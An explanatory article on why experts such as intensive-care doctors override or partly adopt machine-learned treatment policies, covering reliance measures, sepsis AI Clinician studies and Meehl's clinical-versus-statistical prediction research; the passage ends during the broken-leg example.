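# Why domain experts reject machine-learned policies that contradict their expectations, and which explanations change their minds

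## What happens when an expert and a learned policy disagree

A machine-learned policy is a rule, learned from data, that assigns an action to each situation that can arise. Experts use such policies, and simpler recommendation algorithms, as advice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) gives the examples of a doctor deciding whether to test a patient, a judge reading a risk score and a manager deciding whom to hire. Each of them makes the final decision and can override the model by doing something other than what it recommends. Researchers disagree about why experts override. Some find mostly human error in the overrides, while others find knowledge that the model lacks. The answer affects what kind of explanation, if any, should change the expert's mind.

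### Policies, rewards and action values

When a navigation app guides a driver across a city, the state is the information the app has at a given moment, such as the car's position, the time of day and the traffic readings. The actions are the turns available at the next junction. Each stretch of road yields a reward, a number that scores what has just happened. The reward could be minus the number of minutes the stretch took, so that the fastest trip has the highest total. The policy is the rule that gives the turn to take in every state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, defines the goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards from the starting state onwards.

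Reinforcement learning trains such a policy on the rewards that follow sequences of actions. A classifier learns from examples labelled with the correct answer, but nobody has labelled the correct turn at every junction in the city. The records show only which way drivers went and how long they took, so the learning method has to infer which of the many turns in a trip helped shorten it.

Many methods do this by estimating action values. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the action value Q(s, a) as the expected return, or total future reward, from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose that turning left leads into a slow side street, which takes four minutes and leaves 16 minutes to drive. Going straight takes one minute, but a queue at the bridge brings the rest of the trip to 24. The action values, in negative minutes, are −20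 and −25, so the app recommends the left turn. A driver who compares only the next stretch sees four minutes against one and may well conclude that the app is broken.

A recommendation is harder to check than a prediction or a diagnosis. Anyone at the bridge can check the prediction "There is a queue at the bridge", and a doctor can often confirm a diagnosis with a further test. The merit of "Turn left" depends on everything that will follow the turn, compared with everything that would have followed a different one. That merit may show only after many later steps, and one slow trip does not refute the recommendation, because an action value is an average.

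Action values also assume that every later decision follows the policy, and an expert in charge may decide otherwise. The −20 for turning left holds only if the driver keeps following the app. A driver who turns left, dislikes the side street and doubles back to the main road has made the detour for no benefit. Likewise, the −25 is the value of going straight on once and following the app thereafter. An experienced driver who goes straight on may have a different route in mind, including a way round the bridge, and the −25 does not measure the value of that route.

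### Four sources of disagreement

Suppose the driver ignores the app and goes straight on. One possible reason is that the driver saw a removal van blocking the side street an hour ago. Private information is what the expert knows about a case that the model was never given. McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring manager, for instance, learns things about an applicant in conversation that are not in the file. The sensible response is to give the model the missing fact if possible, and otherwise to let the expert act on it.

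The driver may instead want something else from the trip, such as passing a pharmacy or avoiding a toll. McLaughlin and Spiess also allow for this, since their manager may prefer applicants who are pleasant to work with over those likely to perform well. More evidence about travel times would not resolve this disagreement. Somebody has to decide which goal should count, and then either change the reward or ask the expert to accept the current one.

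The expert may instead have a false belief about what an action will lead to. For example, the driver may think the bridge is clear at this hour because it was clear five years ago. Evidence and explanation matter most in this case, because the expert is the one who is mistaken.

The model may also be wrong. Its data may predate new traffic lights, or contain very few trips through this junction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment on New York apartment prices that included a clear example of a model error. The model was a linear formula that added $350,000 for every bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. In such a case the model needs repair, and an explanation that leads the expert to drop the objection does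 harm.

The four causes can occur together, and an override alone is not enough to tell which of them produced it. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2021) studies this problem in judges' decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. A judge's choices may differ from a model's because the judge weighs the costs of detention differently, learned something in the courtroom, or predicts badly. Rambachan proves that without further assumptions, no record of decisions can establish that a judge predicts badly, since some set of preferences or some private information will always fit the choices.

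Two additions make it possible to test whether judges misjudge risk. The first is an assumption that certain facts, such as a defendant's record of missed court dates, affect only the judge's estimate of risk. The second is a limit on how often detained defendants would have missed court if released, which Rambachan gets from the nearly random assignment of cases to judges in New York City. The test then looks for judges who release one group of defendants while detaining another whose risk is lower even when estimated as high as the data allow. By this test, at least 20% of the city's judges between 2008 and 2013 made systematic mistakes about who would fail to appear. This figure depends on the assumption about which facts affect only the estimate of risk. Few workplaces where experts override a model have anything like random assignment to provide the second addition.

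### When overriding pays

Asking who is more accurate is the wrong way to decide whether the expert or the model should prevail, as an invented example shows. There are 1,000 cases, each with one right option and one wrong one. The model picks the right option in 800 cases and the expert, working alone, in 750.

| | Expert right | Expert wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 675 | 125 | 800 |
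| Model wrong | 75 | 125 | 200 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

With only two options, the expert and the model disagree exactly when one of them is right and the other is wrong. This happens in 200 cases, and the model is right in 125 of them. If the expert never overrides the model, 800 decisions are right. If the expert overrides it in every disagreement, 750 are right, so always deferring is better than always overriding.

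If the expert overrides the model in only 80 of the 200 disagreements and is right in 60 of them, the overrides correct 60 of the model's errors and introduce 20 new ones. The total is then 800 + 60 − 20 = 840 correct decisions, which is better than either could do alone. The expert improves the result despite being less accurate than the model, both overall and across the 200 disagreements. If the expert had picked the 80 cases at random from the disagreements, about 30 of the overrides would have been right and 50 wrong, for a total of 780.

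Whether an expert's involvement improves accuracy depends on who is right in the cases the expert overrides. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) state this formally in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. Final accuracy is the share of cases in which the person correctly follows the model plus the share in which the person correctly overrides it. The model's own accuracy is the share correctly followed plus the share wrongly overridden. The gain from involving a person is therefore the share of correct overrides minus the share of wrong ones.

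There is a limit to how often an expert can override the model without lowering accuracy. The model in the example is wrong in 200 cases, so an expert who overrides it more than 400 times must be wrong in more than half of those overrides, and the number of correct decisions falls below 800 however good the expert's judgement is.

The simple count assumes two options and equal stakes. With more options, a person can reject a wrong recommendation and choose something just as wrong. One good override may also outweigh ten bad ones if the stakes are unequal. McLaughlin and Spiess account for unequal stakes by splitting the expected outcome into the outcome if the recommendations took effect directly and the gain or loss when people depart from them. For a learned policy, that second part has to include everything that happens after the departure.

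In the apartment experiment, participants saw the model's price and then gave their own, which could depart from it. On ten ordinary apartments, their estimates were further from the true price, on average, than the model's. On the one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, their estimates were closer than the model's, although people who had never seen the model did better still.

Findings from working professionals are also mixed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined staff who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. The screeners were less likely to follow the score when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of the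 risk, even though an override required a supervisor's approval. Such selectivity can make overriding worthwhile, but a lower rate of following bad scores does not by itself establish that good overrides outnumbered bad ones.

### Concordance and weight of advice

Studies of how people use a model's advice usually measure concordance or weight of advice. They seldom start by counting right and wrong overrides.

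Concordance, which some studies call the agreement fraction, is the share of decisions in which the human's choice matches the model's recommendation. Experts with the same concordance can differ in accuracy. In the example, the expert who overrides 80 times has a concordance of 92%. If all 80 overrides are wrong, the expert ends up with 720 right decisions. An expert who overrides in all 75 cases where that is correct, and in five where it is not, ends up with 870. Schoeffer and colleagues give an example with ten decisions and a model that is right in seven. A person who follows the model seven times may finish with anything from 40% to 100% accuracy.

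A single figure for how often experts agree with a policy combines two kinds of error. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes separating the loss from following advice too often or too rarely from the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

Concordance also doesn't measure how much the model influenced the expert. In 800 of the 1,000 cases, the expert would have chosen the same option without the model. For this reason, *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) measures appropriate reliance only in cases where the person's first answer differed from the model's.

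Weight of advice is a measure of influence. It requires a judgement before the advice and another after it:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

Say the driver expects the trip to take 30 minutes, the app shows 20, and the driver settles on 25. The weight of advice is (25 − 30) / (20 − 30), or 0.5. A driver who ignores the app scores 0 and one who adopts its figure scores 1. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explain what this adds. A final estimate close to the model's may come from a person who started far away and moved, or from one who started close and stayed put. Concordance and similar measures of closeness cannot separate those two people, and weight of advice can. (Their version uses absolute distances, which has the odd result that a driver who moves from 30 minutes to 35 also scores 0.5.)

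The measure is undefined when the first judgement already equals the advice, and it works only for quantities that can vary by degrees. For a choice between options, researchers instead report the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the model's answer. Asking for a first judgement can also alter the second, because people may anchor on the first. Schoeffer and colleagues add that in many real decisions, people make no separate judgement before they see the model's output.

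More seriously, weight of advice does not measure whether the change improved the estimate. If the trip really takes 32 minutes, the driver who moved from 30 to 25 has made the estimate worse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise distinguishes how far people rely on a model, which weight of advice and switching rates describe, from whether they should have relied on it, which is harder to measure.

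One way to measure this is to split the disagreements by who was right. In the example, the model was right in 125 of them, and the expert adopted the model's choice in 105 of those, or 84%. The expert was right in the other 75 and kept their own choice in 60, or 80%. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls these two rates relative AI-reliance and relative self-reliance. An intervention that only makes people more compliant will raise the first and lower the second, which a concordance figure would not show. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure appropriate reliance and found the pair of rates in about half of them. But 20 of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers, so these better measures have so far produced little evidence about experts.

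Judging whether an expert was right to override a policy requires a known right answer. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, point out that real decisions reveal the outcome only of the option somebody chose. In their lending experiment, they had to use estimated returns to decide which answers counted as correct. Similarly, a driver who takes one route never finds out how long another would have taken. The problem compounds over a long sequence of decisions, because every later step has its own unobserved alternatives. Researchers can use records of what other people did to estimate how a policy would have performed, which is called off-policy evaluation, but their judgment of an override then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

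## A case in detail: intensive-care doctors and a learned sepsis treatment policy

Doctors treating sepsis in intensive care make a long sequence of decisions for each patient. The AI Clinician, published in 2018, is a policy for these decisions that researchers trained with reinforcement learning. Research groups in Pittsburgh and London have since shown clinicians its recommendations, or similar ones, and recorded what they did. Many clinicians accepted part of a recommendation and changed the rest, a response that is missed when advice is counted only as followed or overridden.

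Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, leaving the organs with too little blood. Doctors can raise the pressure with intravenous fluids, which add volume to the circulation, or with vasopressors, drugs such as noradrenaline that narrow the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill the patient. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a paper on accountability and safety, the traditional approach is to give fluids first, usually at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight (about two litres for a 70 kg patient), and to add vasopressors if the pressure stays too low. Specialists still disagree about the right balance between the two.

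### How the AI Clinician arrives at a dose

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues built the policy from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a teaching hospital in Boston (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018). They split up to three days of each record, around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour blocks. Each block held 48 variables, including blood pressure, laboratory results, age and earlier illnesses, as well as the fluids and vasopressors the patient received.

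A clustering algorithm then sorted the blocks into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group became a state. A patient may be in one state at noon and in another at four o'clock. The model treats all patients in a state alike, regardless of how they got there.

Each action combines one of five fluid levels with one of five vasopressor levels, which makes 25 possible actions for each block. The lowest level of each treatment is no dose, and the other four divide the non-zero doses in the records into quarters. The model has no action for changing the antibiotic, doing an ultrasound scan or waiting an hour to see how the patient responds.

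The only rewards come at the end, with +100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient has died. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, explaining why they did not reward a better blood pressure reading. They argued that treatments that improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels in the short run can worsen survival, and that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against making the numbers look good.

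To estimate what each action leads to, the researchers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after receiving it. The action value then follows from the formula

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + 0.99 × V(s′)]

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the share of patients who moved to state s′ after receiving action a in state s. R(s′) is the reward on arrival, and V(s′) is the value of following the policy from there. The factor 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. Ignoring this discount, a value of 60 means 80% of patients survive, since 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

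In an example with invented numbers, the patients in one state have low blood pressure. After a dose of fluid, 60% move to a state worth 70 and 40% to a state worth 20. After a low dose of vasopressor, 80% move to the better state and 20% to the worse one. No reward has arrived yet, so the value of the fluid is 0.99 × (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20) = 49.5 and that of the vasopressor is 0.99 × (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20) = 59.4.

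Policy iteration uses these values to improve a policy. The algorithm starts with a random policy, computes the value of every state under it, and switches each state to the action with the highest value. If the current policy gives fluid in the example state, the algorithm switches it to the vasopressor. That switch raises the value of the state, which changes the action values in every state that leads to it. The algorithm therefore recomputes all the values and repeats the switching until no switch improves the policy.

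The value behind a recommendation is thus an estimate of survival three months later. It does not estimate how the dose will affect the patient's blood pressure in the next hour, which a doctor may want to know.

Komorowski and colleagues left out transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that the policy would choose among treatments that doctors had actually used. Some of its recommendations were still unusual. In 237 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action 5% of the time or less. In the other 513 they had chosen it more often, though possibly still in only a small share of cases. In records from a second group of American hospitals, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have given them 30% of the time, with less fluid on average.

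Komorowski and colleagues estimated from past records that the policy would do better than the doctors, an estimate that other researchers dispute. They also wrote that the system was nowhere near ready to direct treatment.

### Four cases in which the model departed from usual practice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician on a newer version of the Boston data and showed its recommendations to 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American academic hospital system. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior group. The others were fellows in training and advanced practice providers, who also make their own decisions about sepsis treatment.

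Each clinician worked through the records of four real patients over a video call while thinking aloud. Sivaraman and colleagues picked moments when the model recommended a different strategy from the one doctors had most often chosen for similar patients. In one case, a 76-year-old woman on a ventilator had low blood pressure. The model recommended more vasopressor and no change in fluids, but most attending physicians who reviewed her case without the model's advice wanted more fluid and no change in vasopressor.

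The clinicians saw a different display with each patient, always in this order:

- For the first patient, they had no recommendation.
- For the second, they read a recommendation in plain text.
- For the third, the text came with a chart of the five measurements that had contributed most to placing the patient in a particular state.
- For the fourth, the text came with a chart that ranked five possible treatments by their estimated value and showed how often doctors had chosen each one.

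Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the chart of measurements than when it came as text alone. They also said that the version with the chart gave them more confidence. The chart of measurements scored higher than the chart of alternative treatments on both usefulness and confidence, but those differences could have been due to chance.

Their decisions hardly changed. The clinicians agreed with the model on both fluids and vasopressors (full concordance) in about 42% of decisions with each of the three kinds of advice, and in 33% with no advice. Each percentage comes from 24 decisions, so the difference is about ten matches against eight. That is too few decisions to establish that the recommendations affected concordance, or to rule out a modest effect of the explanations. The fixed order adds to the uncertainty, because the clinicians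 had more practice by the time they saw the charts.

The answer options were also coarse, since clinicians chose only whether to start or increase each treatment, reduce or stop it, or leave it unchanged. On that scale, the model's recommendation matched what most attending physicians chose unaided in two of the four cases. Some of the concordance therefore came from cases where clinicians had little to disagree with except the dose.

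A different comparison suggests that the advice did influence clinicians' decisions. The share of decisions that matched what most attending physicians had chosen unaided was 63% without the advice and 50% with it. But of the 36 assisted decisions that differed from the attending majority, only six agreed fully with the model's recommendation.

### Negotiation as a third response

To find out what happened in the other decisions, Sivaraman and colleagues analysed what the clinicians said while deciding and sorted the decisions into four groups. The table shows how the advice affected the 72 decisions that clinicians made with access to it.

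| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions | Not influenced | Partly adopted | Fully adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Negotiate | 12 | 36 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 72 | 45 | 15 | 12 |

The seven clinicians in the Ignore group chose a treatment based on their own assessment and kept to it. Some never mentioned the recommendation, although it was on the screen. Others argued against it, and a few became less sure of themselves but didn't change their decision. One said the recommendation had made them think more about starting vasopressors, but still gave the fluid.

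The three clinicians in the Consider group followed the model when they were uncertain and overrode it when they were not, as most studies of advice assume people will. The two in the Trust group let it shape every decision at least in part. Both were attending physicians, but the groups did not appear to differ by seniority.

Half of the clinicians negotiated, judging the parts of a recommendation separately. Some accepted the advice on one drug and rejected it on the other. Some agreed with the general plan but changed the dose, while one was glad to follow the model on the exact amount of fluid after agreeing with the "big picture". Others changed the timing. When the model recommended starting a small dose of noradrenaline, one clinician preferred to give fluids first and add the drug within a couple of hours if the fluids did not work.

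Clinicians in the Negotiate group were more willing to follow a surprising recommendation when the patient seemed stable. They also used the charts more than the other groups did. One had wanted to restart vasopressors, saw that very few doctors had done so for similar patients, and chose fluids instead. On average, the Negotiate group rated the advice 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 2.8 among everyone else.

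Negotiation makes it harder to measure whether clinicians follow a policy and to predict what the policy will achieve. Under full concordance, a clinician who takes half of the advice, or all of it two hours later, counts as disagreeing. The model's estimate applies to one pair of doses, and a clinician who accepts the fluid but not the vasopressor has chosen another of the 25 actions, which has its own value. The model has no value for a plan to add the vasopressor later depending on how the patient responds.

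### The reasons clinicians gave

Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to examine the patient. They mentioned ultrasound and a test in which the doctor raises the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. Several also wanted to see how ill the patient looked. They regarded such signs as better evidence than anything in the model's data, a view that rests partly on tacit knowledge. However, bedside signs cannot explain the disagreements in this experiment, because the clinicians could not examine the patient and worked from roughly the same data as the model.

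The doses put some of the clinicians off. The middle of the five fluid levels was 75 mL over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". It was so low because the levels came from dividing the recorded doses into equal groups, and most blocks in the records contained little fluid. The four-hour interval was also a problem, because clinicians were used to giving fluid, checking the effect after an hour or two and then deciding again. Several would not commit to a riskier treatment for four hours.

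Eight clinicians expected the model to repeat the guidelines. One objected that "we never jump straight to vasopressors", and another was losing faith in the system because it recommended them for a patient whose blood pressure did not seem low. Five compared the advice with their own habits, and one of them said a recommendation was not useful if it differed from what they would personally do. Experts who apply this test will reject a policy whenever it offers something new. One clinician went furthest, suggesting that the developers should win doctors over by showing that the model agreed with the doctors' past decisions 95% of the time. Such a model might save doctors some work, but it could not improve treatment much.

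Clinicians also wanted evidence that using the system improved outcomes, preferably from a randomised trial in a leading journal, but no such trial existed. They added that good average results would not settle how to treat an individual patient.

The explanations prompted new objections. One clinician could not see why low blood urea should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors. Another had expected the pressure in the central veins to matter and did not find it on the chart. Their confusion is understandable, because the chart explained only why the model had placed the patient in a certain state. The clinicians were questioning why the model recommended one treatment over another for patients in that state, which the chart did not explain.

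### The Imperial College experiments

The Imperial College group that had built the AI Clinician asked doctors for exact doses. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), 86 intensive-care doctors read a series of patient records on a computer and prescribed fluid and vasopressor for each patient for the next hour. With each record, they saw either no added information, the range of doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommendation, or the recommendation with an explanation. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average for the assigned state. Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could compare their doses.

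Adding an explanation to the recommendation had no measurable further effect on doctors' doses. When doctors saw the recommendation alone, their fluid doses differed by 90 mL per hour on average from those of doctors without added information. When they also saw the explanation, the difference was 85 mL per hour. The average shift in vasopressor dose was the same in both conditions. Seeing other doctors' doses produced a somewhat smaller shift in fluid of 70 mL per hour, which was not statistically significant.

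These figures measure how far doses moved in either direction, so they do not show that the doctors moved towards the advice or that their treatment improved. The doctors' prescriptions became more alike when the recommended dose was lower than what they usually gave, but more varied when it was higher.

Doctors who said the explanations were useful did not follow the explained recommendations more closely than doctors who called the explanations useless. Neither years of experience nor attitudes to AI clearly predicted how closely doctors followed the advice. Some doctors commented that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues saw a dilemma: a model may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors do not notice, but an explanation based on those patterns is unlikely to persuade them.

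In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) moved the experiment into a simulated hospital room, with a mannequin to examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Thirty-eight doctors each treated six patients. They prescribed doses, saw a recommendation on a large screen and then prescribed again, so the researchers could compare each doctor's decisions before and after the advice. The researchers also asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommended treatment if a machine were about to give it automatically.

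The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of taking them from the AI Clinician, and made four of each doctor's six safe and two dangerous. One dangerous recommendation was to sharply increase the vasopressor dose for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and whose blood pressure was already high.

In 105 of 228 cases (46%), doctors changed their prescription after seeing the advice. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. For 92% of the unsafe ones, they said they would either stop the recommendation or ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Junior doctors asked for such an opinion far more often than senior doctors did. After each doctor had judged one of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind, and two junior doctors then accepted it.

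The doctors could clearly tell safe advice from unsafe advice, but the dangerous doses were extreme by design, and subtler errors would be harder to catch. Weight of advice, which measures how far doctors moved their prescriptions toward a recommendation, did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations, so a doctor may refuse to let a machine give a dose and still adjust the prescription toward it.

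Half of the 38 doctors also provided usable eye-tracking data. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used it in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* to test a common argument for explanations, that doctors will consult them to find out what is wrong with bad advice. The screen showed four explanations at once: how much better the recommended action's value was than the alternatives', the predicted change in short-term mortality, the five most important measurements, and the three past cases that had most influenced the model.

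The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen 962 times on average when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the increase was in how often they looked at the recommendation itself. Their eyes settled on individual explanations 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, a difference that could have been chance in such a small sample. They did not look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice. As in the earlier experiment, what doctors said about an explanation's usefulness did not match their behaviour. How useful they said it was had no relation to how much they looked at it.

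This is weak evidence against explanations in general. The researchers showed identical explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case, so the text and charts could not have helped doctors spot the unsafe one, and doctors lost nothing by paying them little attention. The experiment does show that doctors can reject dangerous advice without help from an explanation, by comparing the advice with their own view of the patient.

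### Improving on poor advice in complex cases

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, measured whether doctors with AI advice chose better treatments than doctors without it, which none of the experiments above had done. They studied 228 American critical-care physicians and used six patient cases in which treatment was unusually hard to decide. They expected advice to matter most in such cases because guidelines already cover the simple ones. A small set of interviews in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* is consistent with this expectation. The five clinicians who discussed a sepsis case were sceptical of AI for routine first steps and more open to it for complex decisions.

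This experiment used a newer model than the AI Clinician, described in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues, 2026). It finds 100 past cases that resemble the patient's, groups them by the treatment they received over the next four hours, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. It therefore compares single steps by their eventual outcome, rather than working out the best sequence of steps as policy iteration does.

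Before the experiment, five specialists with 15 to 22 years of intensive-care experience rated every treatment option for every patient without seeing the model's output. The scale ran from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). If their ratings of an option differed by more than three points, they discussed it and agreed on a score. Otherwise, the researchers used the median. The "optimal" treatment was the one with the highest score for that patient. Up to four treatments tied for the highest score, and all of them then counted as optimal. Nobody knows whether these treatments would have saved more patients. For some patients, even the best option scored only 5.

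The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, a list of two or three options to consider, or a list of one to three options to avoid. Each physician also decided one case without any advice. Earlier research had suggested that less prescriptive advice would make doctors think for themselves and protect them from the model's mistakes.

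| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation scored 56.3%, compared with 47.1% for physicians without advice, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. A supplementary analysis, which used a looser standard for a good choice and adjusted for the quality of the advice, did find a significant advantage. Physicians with a single recommendation also did much better than the recommendation itself, but this alone is not evidence that the advice helped, because physicians without advice did better than the recommendation too. The clearest result is that a single recommendation led to better decisions than a list of options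 to avoid, the opposite of what the earlier research had suggested.

The physicians' choices suggest how poor advice could have been of some use. Sivaraman and colleagues placed each choice on a grid of treatments, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. Only 27% of the choices matched the single recommendation exactly, though just 8% would have matched without advice. The increase was about the same for poor recommendations as for good ones, so some physicians accepted bad advice.

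Many others chose a treatment next to the recommended one, with the same dose of one drug and one step more or less of the other. The share of such choices rose from 26% to 39% when the recommendation was poor and fell from 49% to 21% when it was good. The rise was not significant by itself, but the fall was, and so was the difference between the two changes. When the recommendation was poor, these neighbouring treatments were far more likely to be optimal than treatments elsewhere on the grid. The physicians had apparently moved towards the advice while correcting it, much as the negotiating clinicians had in 2023. Because the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, it needs confirmation in a new experiment.

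One patient, a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection, arrived with very low blood pressure after a litre of fluid. Physicians who saw the single recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than those without advice to choose to give fluid and start a vasopressor only if she did not respond. The model could not have recommended this plan because its options included no conditional treatments.

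Lists of options did not have the same effect. Opposing suggestions with similar estimated risks frustrated some physicians. The warnings mostly concerned treatments that few physicians would have chosen anyway. When the model wrongly warned against a good treatment, the share of physicians who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. Several physicians who received a single recommendation wrote that it had made them reconsider the patient. One participant felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision.

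The only explanation on the screen was that the recommendation was based on the outcomes of 100 similar patients. In their comments afterwards, 23 physicians asked for a causal explanation of the advice, and no other request was more common.

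## The view that experts lose accuracy by overriding

Seven of the 24 clinicians in the first sepsis experiment kept to their own assessment instead of following the model's advice. Psychologists in a tradition that goes back to the 1950s argue that experts who override a well-tested formula usually lose accuracy. They accept that formulas make mistakes, but argue that experts cannot identify those mistakes reliably enough, so their corrections introduce more errors than they remove.

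### Clinical against statistical prediction

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a case to make a prediction. In clinical prediction, a person studies the information and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed formula combines the information, so the same inputs always give the same answer. Meehl did not object to people gathering the information, and some of the formulas he reviewed used psychiatric staff's impressions of their patients.

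Meehl found about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a statistical formula, on questions such as who would violate parole or recover from a mental illness. In essentially all of them, the formula did at least as well as the experts. In *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove (2005) credits Meehl with an even-handed analysis of how clinicians reason.

Later reviews covered far more studies and came to the same conclusion. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl counted nearly 100 studies in a 1989 article in *Science*, *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. Meehl's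 own summary was slightly more favourable to formulas. In a 1996 preface, reproduced in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, he wrote that no more than 5% of studies favoured the clinician.

The average advantage of formulas over experts is modest, and in many of the studies the two did about equally well. Supporters of formulas count a tie in the formula's favour, because it costs almost nothing to apply and an expert's time is expensive.

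Most of these studies compared experts working alone with a formula working alone, so they don't show whether experts could improve on a formula after seeing its answer. The 1989 article describes two studies that address this question. In one, clinicians used personality test scores to decide whether patients were neurotic or psychotic. A simple sum of five scores was right in 70% of cases, and no clinician matched it, even after extensive practice with feedback. The researchers then gave some of the clinicians the formula's answer for each patient, told them how accurate it was and let them use it as they wished. Most improved a little, but all of them would have done better by always following the formula.

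In the other study, clinicians looked for signs of progressive brain dysfunction in intelligence test results. A statistical rule identified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians identified 58% correctly without the rule's answer and 75% with it, while inexperienced clinicians identified 63% and 68%. The rule's answer helped both groups, but they would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

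Much of the formula's advantage comes from consistency. An expert may weigh the same facts differently on Monday and on Friday because of tiredness or a memorable recent case. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes described a data set in which judges predicted the grades of graduate students. The average judge's predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real grades, while a linear formula built only to imitate each judge's predictions reached 0.50. The formula used no information that the judge lacked. It did better because it applied the judge's own way of weighing the facts without the day-to-day variation.

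Experts also seldom learn whether their predictions were right. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, give the example of parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Interviewers' ratings of offenders' prospects had almost no relation to what the offenders did after release. A formula using three items from the offenders' records did predict their behavior, though not strongly. Interviewers who never hear what happened to the offenders have no way to discover that their ratings were poor predictors.

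The philosophers Bishop and Trout draw the most radical conclusion from this research. They write that experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence, and that experts should sometimes follow the result of a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old to calculate.

The argument against overriding applies to a learned policy only when there is good evidence that the policy performs better than the experts. The early studies met this condition because researchers had tested the formulas on new cases with known outcomes. Many learned policies do not meet it, because past records alone cannot provide such a test for a treatment policy. Whether the AI Clinician performs better than experts is still in dispute.

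### The broken-leg case

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for overriding. Suppose a sociologist has a formula that uses facts such as age and academic field to predict whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. The formula gives a probability of 90%, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would now drop the prediction. The formula has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred in the data used to build it.

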